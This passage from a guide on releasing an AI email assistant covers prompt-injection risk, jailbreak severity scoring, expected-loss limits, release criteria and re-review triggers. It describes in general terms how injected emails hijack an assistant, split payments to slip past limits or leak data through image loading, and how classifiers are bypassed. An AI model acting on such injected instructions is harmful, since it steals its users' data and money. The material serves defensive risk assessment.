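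The team should also put a date on each rating and expect it to fall, since a layperson can now use an LLM to do searches that once needed an expert.

### Scoring how bad a bypass is

The cost of an attack has to be weighed against what the attacker gains. Anthropic published a draft scale for this, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, after the dispute over Fable 5. It runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

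- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill in using LLMs it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took specialists months, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets 0.

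If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging program. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would be level 0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that a technique counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack needs.

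That is a sensible way to measure what a bypass adds, but it cannot replace an estimate of total harm. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models score as less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous.

The scale also comes from an interested party. Anthropic's main defence in the Fable 5 dispute was that weaker models could produce the same output. If accepted, that argument would put the bypass at level 0 under the draft, whatever its other scores. The rule against lowering a score gives limited protection, since the company could still choose the four scores itself. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws. At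 least one of these partners has been on the other side of such a dispute, since Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass.

People who report jailbreaks have less say. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, says that AI companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, set repair schedules on their own and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. An agreed severity scale could help outsiders if someone other than the developer applied it.

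Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The approach now has wider support but is still not independent. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight.

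### Expected loss and a limit on each action

A severity score rates one bypass, but the email team also needs to know what a year of bypasses might cost. If attackers send 10,000 malicious emails a year to a version of the assistant that can pay invoices, and 2% get through, 200 attacks succeed. The 2% is invented, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives measured rates of a similar size for a different task. In November 2026, the chance that one attempt would break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

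If 200 attacks succeed in a year and each costs the company $50, the yearly loss is $10,000, which the company might accept. If each costs $20,000, the loss is $4 million, and halving the bypass rate would still leave a loss of $2 million. But if ordinary code blocks any payment over $100, and each successful attack triggers one payment, the loss is at most $20,000.

The bypass rate may not stay at 2%, because attackers learn, and once one finds an email that works, others can copy it. The table shows what happens if the rate rises.

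| Bypass rate | Successes | Loss at $50 each | Loss at $20,000 each | Most that can be lost with a $100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | $10,000 | $4 million | $20,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | $250,000 | $100 million | $500,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | $500,000 | $200 million | $1 million |

The limit on each payment holds at any bypass rate, so 10,000 attacks could cost no more than $1 million even if the classifier stopped none of them. To estimate the figures in the other columns, the team has to predict how successful attackers will be next year, which none of its tests can measure.

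Even with a limit on each action, the total loss can grow with the number of actions. An attacker could send more emails, or get the assistant to split $20,000 into 200 payments. The team therefore also needs a limit on the total. If the code allows no more than $300 a day in payments without a person's approval, the yearly loss cannot exceed $109,500, however many attacks succeed.

The payment limit creates extra work, because someone has to approve every larger payment by hand. It also works only for harm that code can measure. A leaked email about a planned merger could cost millions, and a payment limit wouldn't stop it. The equivalent for private data is to restrict where the assistant can send anything at all.

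### Whether a fallible guard can be the only barrier

Many security specialists would conclude that a guard that only probably works must never be the only barrier to serious harm. David C and Willison come close to saying this when they advise limiting the damage an injection could do, and the experiments with adaptive attackers support their advice.

Others count making attacks harder as real protection. Locks and spam filters protect in this way, and the safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on the same idea, with safeguards reducing harm because people run out of patience. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute argues in *Safeguards in 2025+* that "it probably will be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever". The researcher considers it more tractable to make lasting access difficult by finding and fixing each jailbreak quickly.

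Much of the disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind. When an assistant sends a message or pays a bill, any harm comes from an action that ordinary code can block. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the harm is done once the user reads the answer. No permission check can separate a dangerous explanation from a harmless one, so the developer has to use fallible classifiers, restrict who can use the model, or not offer the capability. Identity checks and account bans add further barriers, but these can also fail. The specialists' rule, applied strictly to such a chatbot, would keep any sufficiently capable model from the public.

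How much protection the extra cost provides depends on the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks costing up to $14,000. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model might have $30,000, more than twice that amount. Cost also protects only until somebody publishes the attack, because others can then run it without having to develop it. The UK institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took months to develop but cost about $330 to run.

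Making attacks harder is therefore a reasonable basis for release if an attack takes many requests, the developer can detect and repair a jailbreak before it does much harm, and no hard limit would work. It is a poor basis if one successful attack does lasting damage, or if the developer could easily have added a hard limit. The team can add one to the email assistant, so it should rely on the code around the tools to block attacks and use the classifier to reduce their number.

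### Release criteria for the email assistant

The team should write its criteria before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to set them just below whatever the classifier achieved. This invented set is for a version that can send mail once the user approves it:

| Criterion | Required | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved messages in an adaptive test of the whole assistant | None, and a reviewer confirms that code enforces approval | 0 of 60 goals | Yes |
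| Other ways for data to leave | None open to text from outsiders | Reviewer found image loading, now disabled | Yes |
| Adaptive attacks that pass the classifier within 50 emails | At most 50% of goals | 30% (interval 20–43%) | Yes |
| False alarms on ordinary mail | At most 1% | 0.5% (interval 0.3–0.9%) | Yes |
| Classifier timeouts and errors | The assistant never reads an unchecked email | Held in every forced fault | Yes |
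| Planted attacks that reviewers notice | At least half | 10 of 50 | No |
| Upkeep | A named owner, a deputy and a tested way to turn off sending | In place | Yes |

The result of 0 out of 60 is weak evidence by itself, because the bound from clean tests would still allow a success rate of almost 5%. The stronger evidence is the reviewer's confirmation that no message can leave without approval. That approval requirement is also why the classifier's target is lenient. A team that relied on the classifier alone would need a far stricter target, which this classifier would not meet.

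The assistant fails one criterion, since reviewers noticed only a fifth of the planted attacks. The team could fix its monitoring before release, or release a version that reads mail and shows the user drafts but cannot send anything. Missing an attack would matter less in that version, because a hijacked assistant could do little beyond misleading its user. Lowering the requirement to 20% would be wrong unless the team has a reason it would have accepted before the test.

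Somebody with the authority to delay the release should then sign a short statement of the remaining risk. For the version that cannot send messages, the signer might accept that an injection can still distort a summary, that a user might act on it, and that the company will bear any resulting loss. The signer should not be the engineer who built the classifier.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* covers a system from design to end of life. The team should therefore also decide how to retire the assistant, including when to cancel the mailbox keys and delete the logs.

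### When to decide again

A release decision lasts only as long as the facts it depends on. The team can list in advance the changes that would reopen it:

| Change | What it undermines | Before the team continues |
|---|---|---|
| A new model behind the assistant, or a supplier's update to the old one | The adaptive test | Repeat the test on the new version |
| A new tool or permission | The list of ways data can leave | Review the design before turning it on |
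| Someone reports or publishes a reliable bypass | The estimated cost of an attack | Rescore the attack for a person who merely copies it |
| Users start to handle payments or legal documents | The cost of a failure | Recalculate the expected loss and lower the limits |
| The share of flagged mail doubles, or falls to almost nothing | The threshold, or the assumption that the classifier is running | Check the logs and send a known attack |
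| Six months pass without any of these | The assumption that attackers have not improved | Repeat the adaptive test with current tools |

Supplier updates are easy to miss because a company that rents its model may get a new version without asking for one. The team should keep the model on one version where the supplier allows it, and otherwise run its regression set every day.

Outsiders who find a bypass will report it to the team only if they have a reason to. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute see bug bounties as a potentially useful way to keep safeguards effective after release. A small team may not be able to afford large prizes, but it can thank people publicly and tell them what it fixed.

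The approval should also have an expiry date that code enforces. If nobody has signed a new approval by then, the assistant loses its permission to send mail and goes back to showing drafts. If the team forgets the review, it has a less useful assistant instead of one whose approval rests on old evidence.
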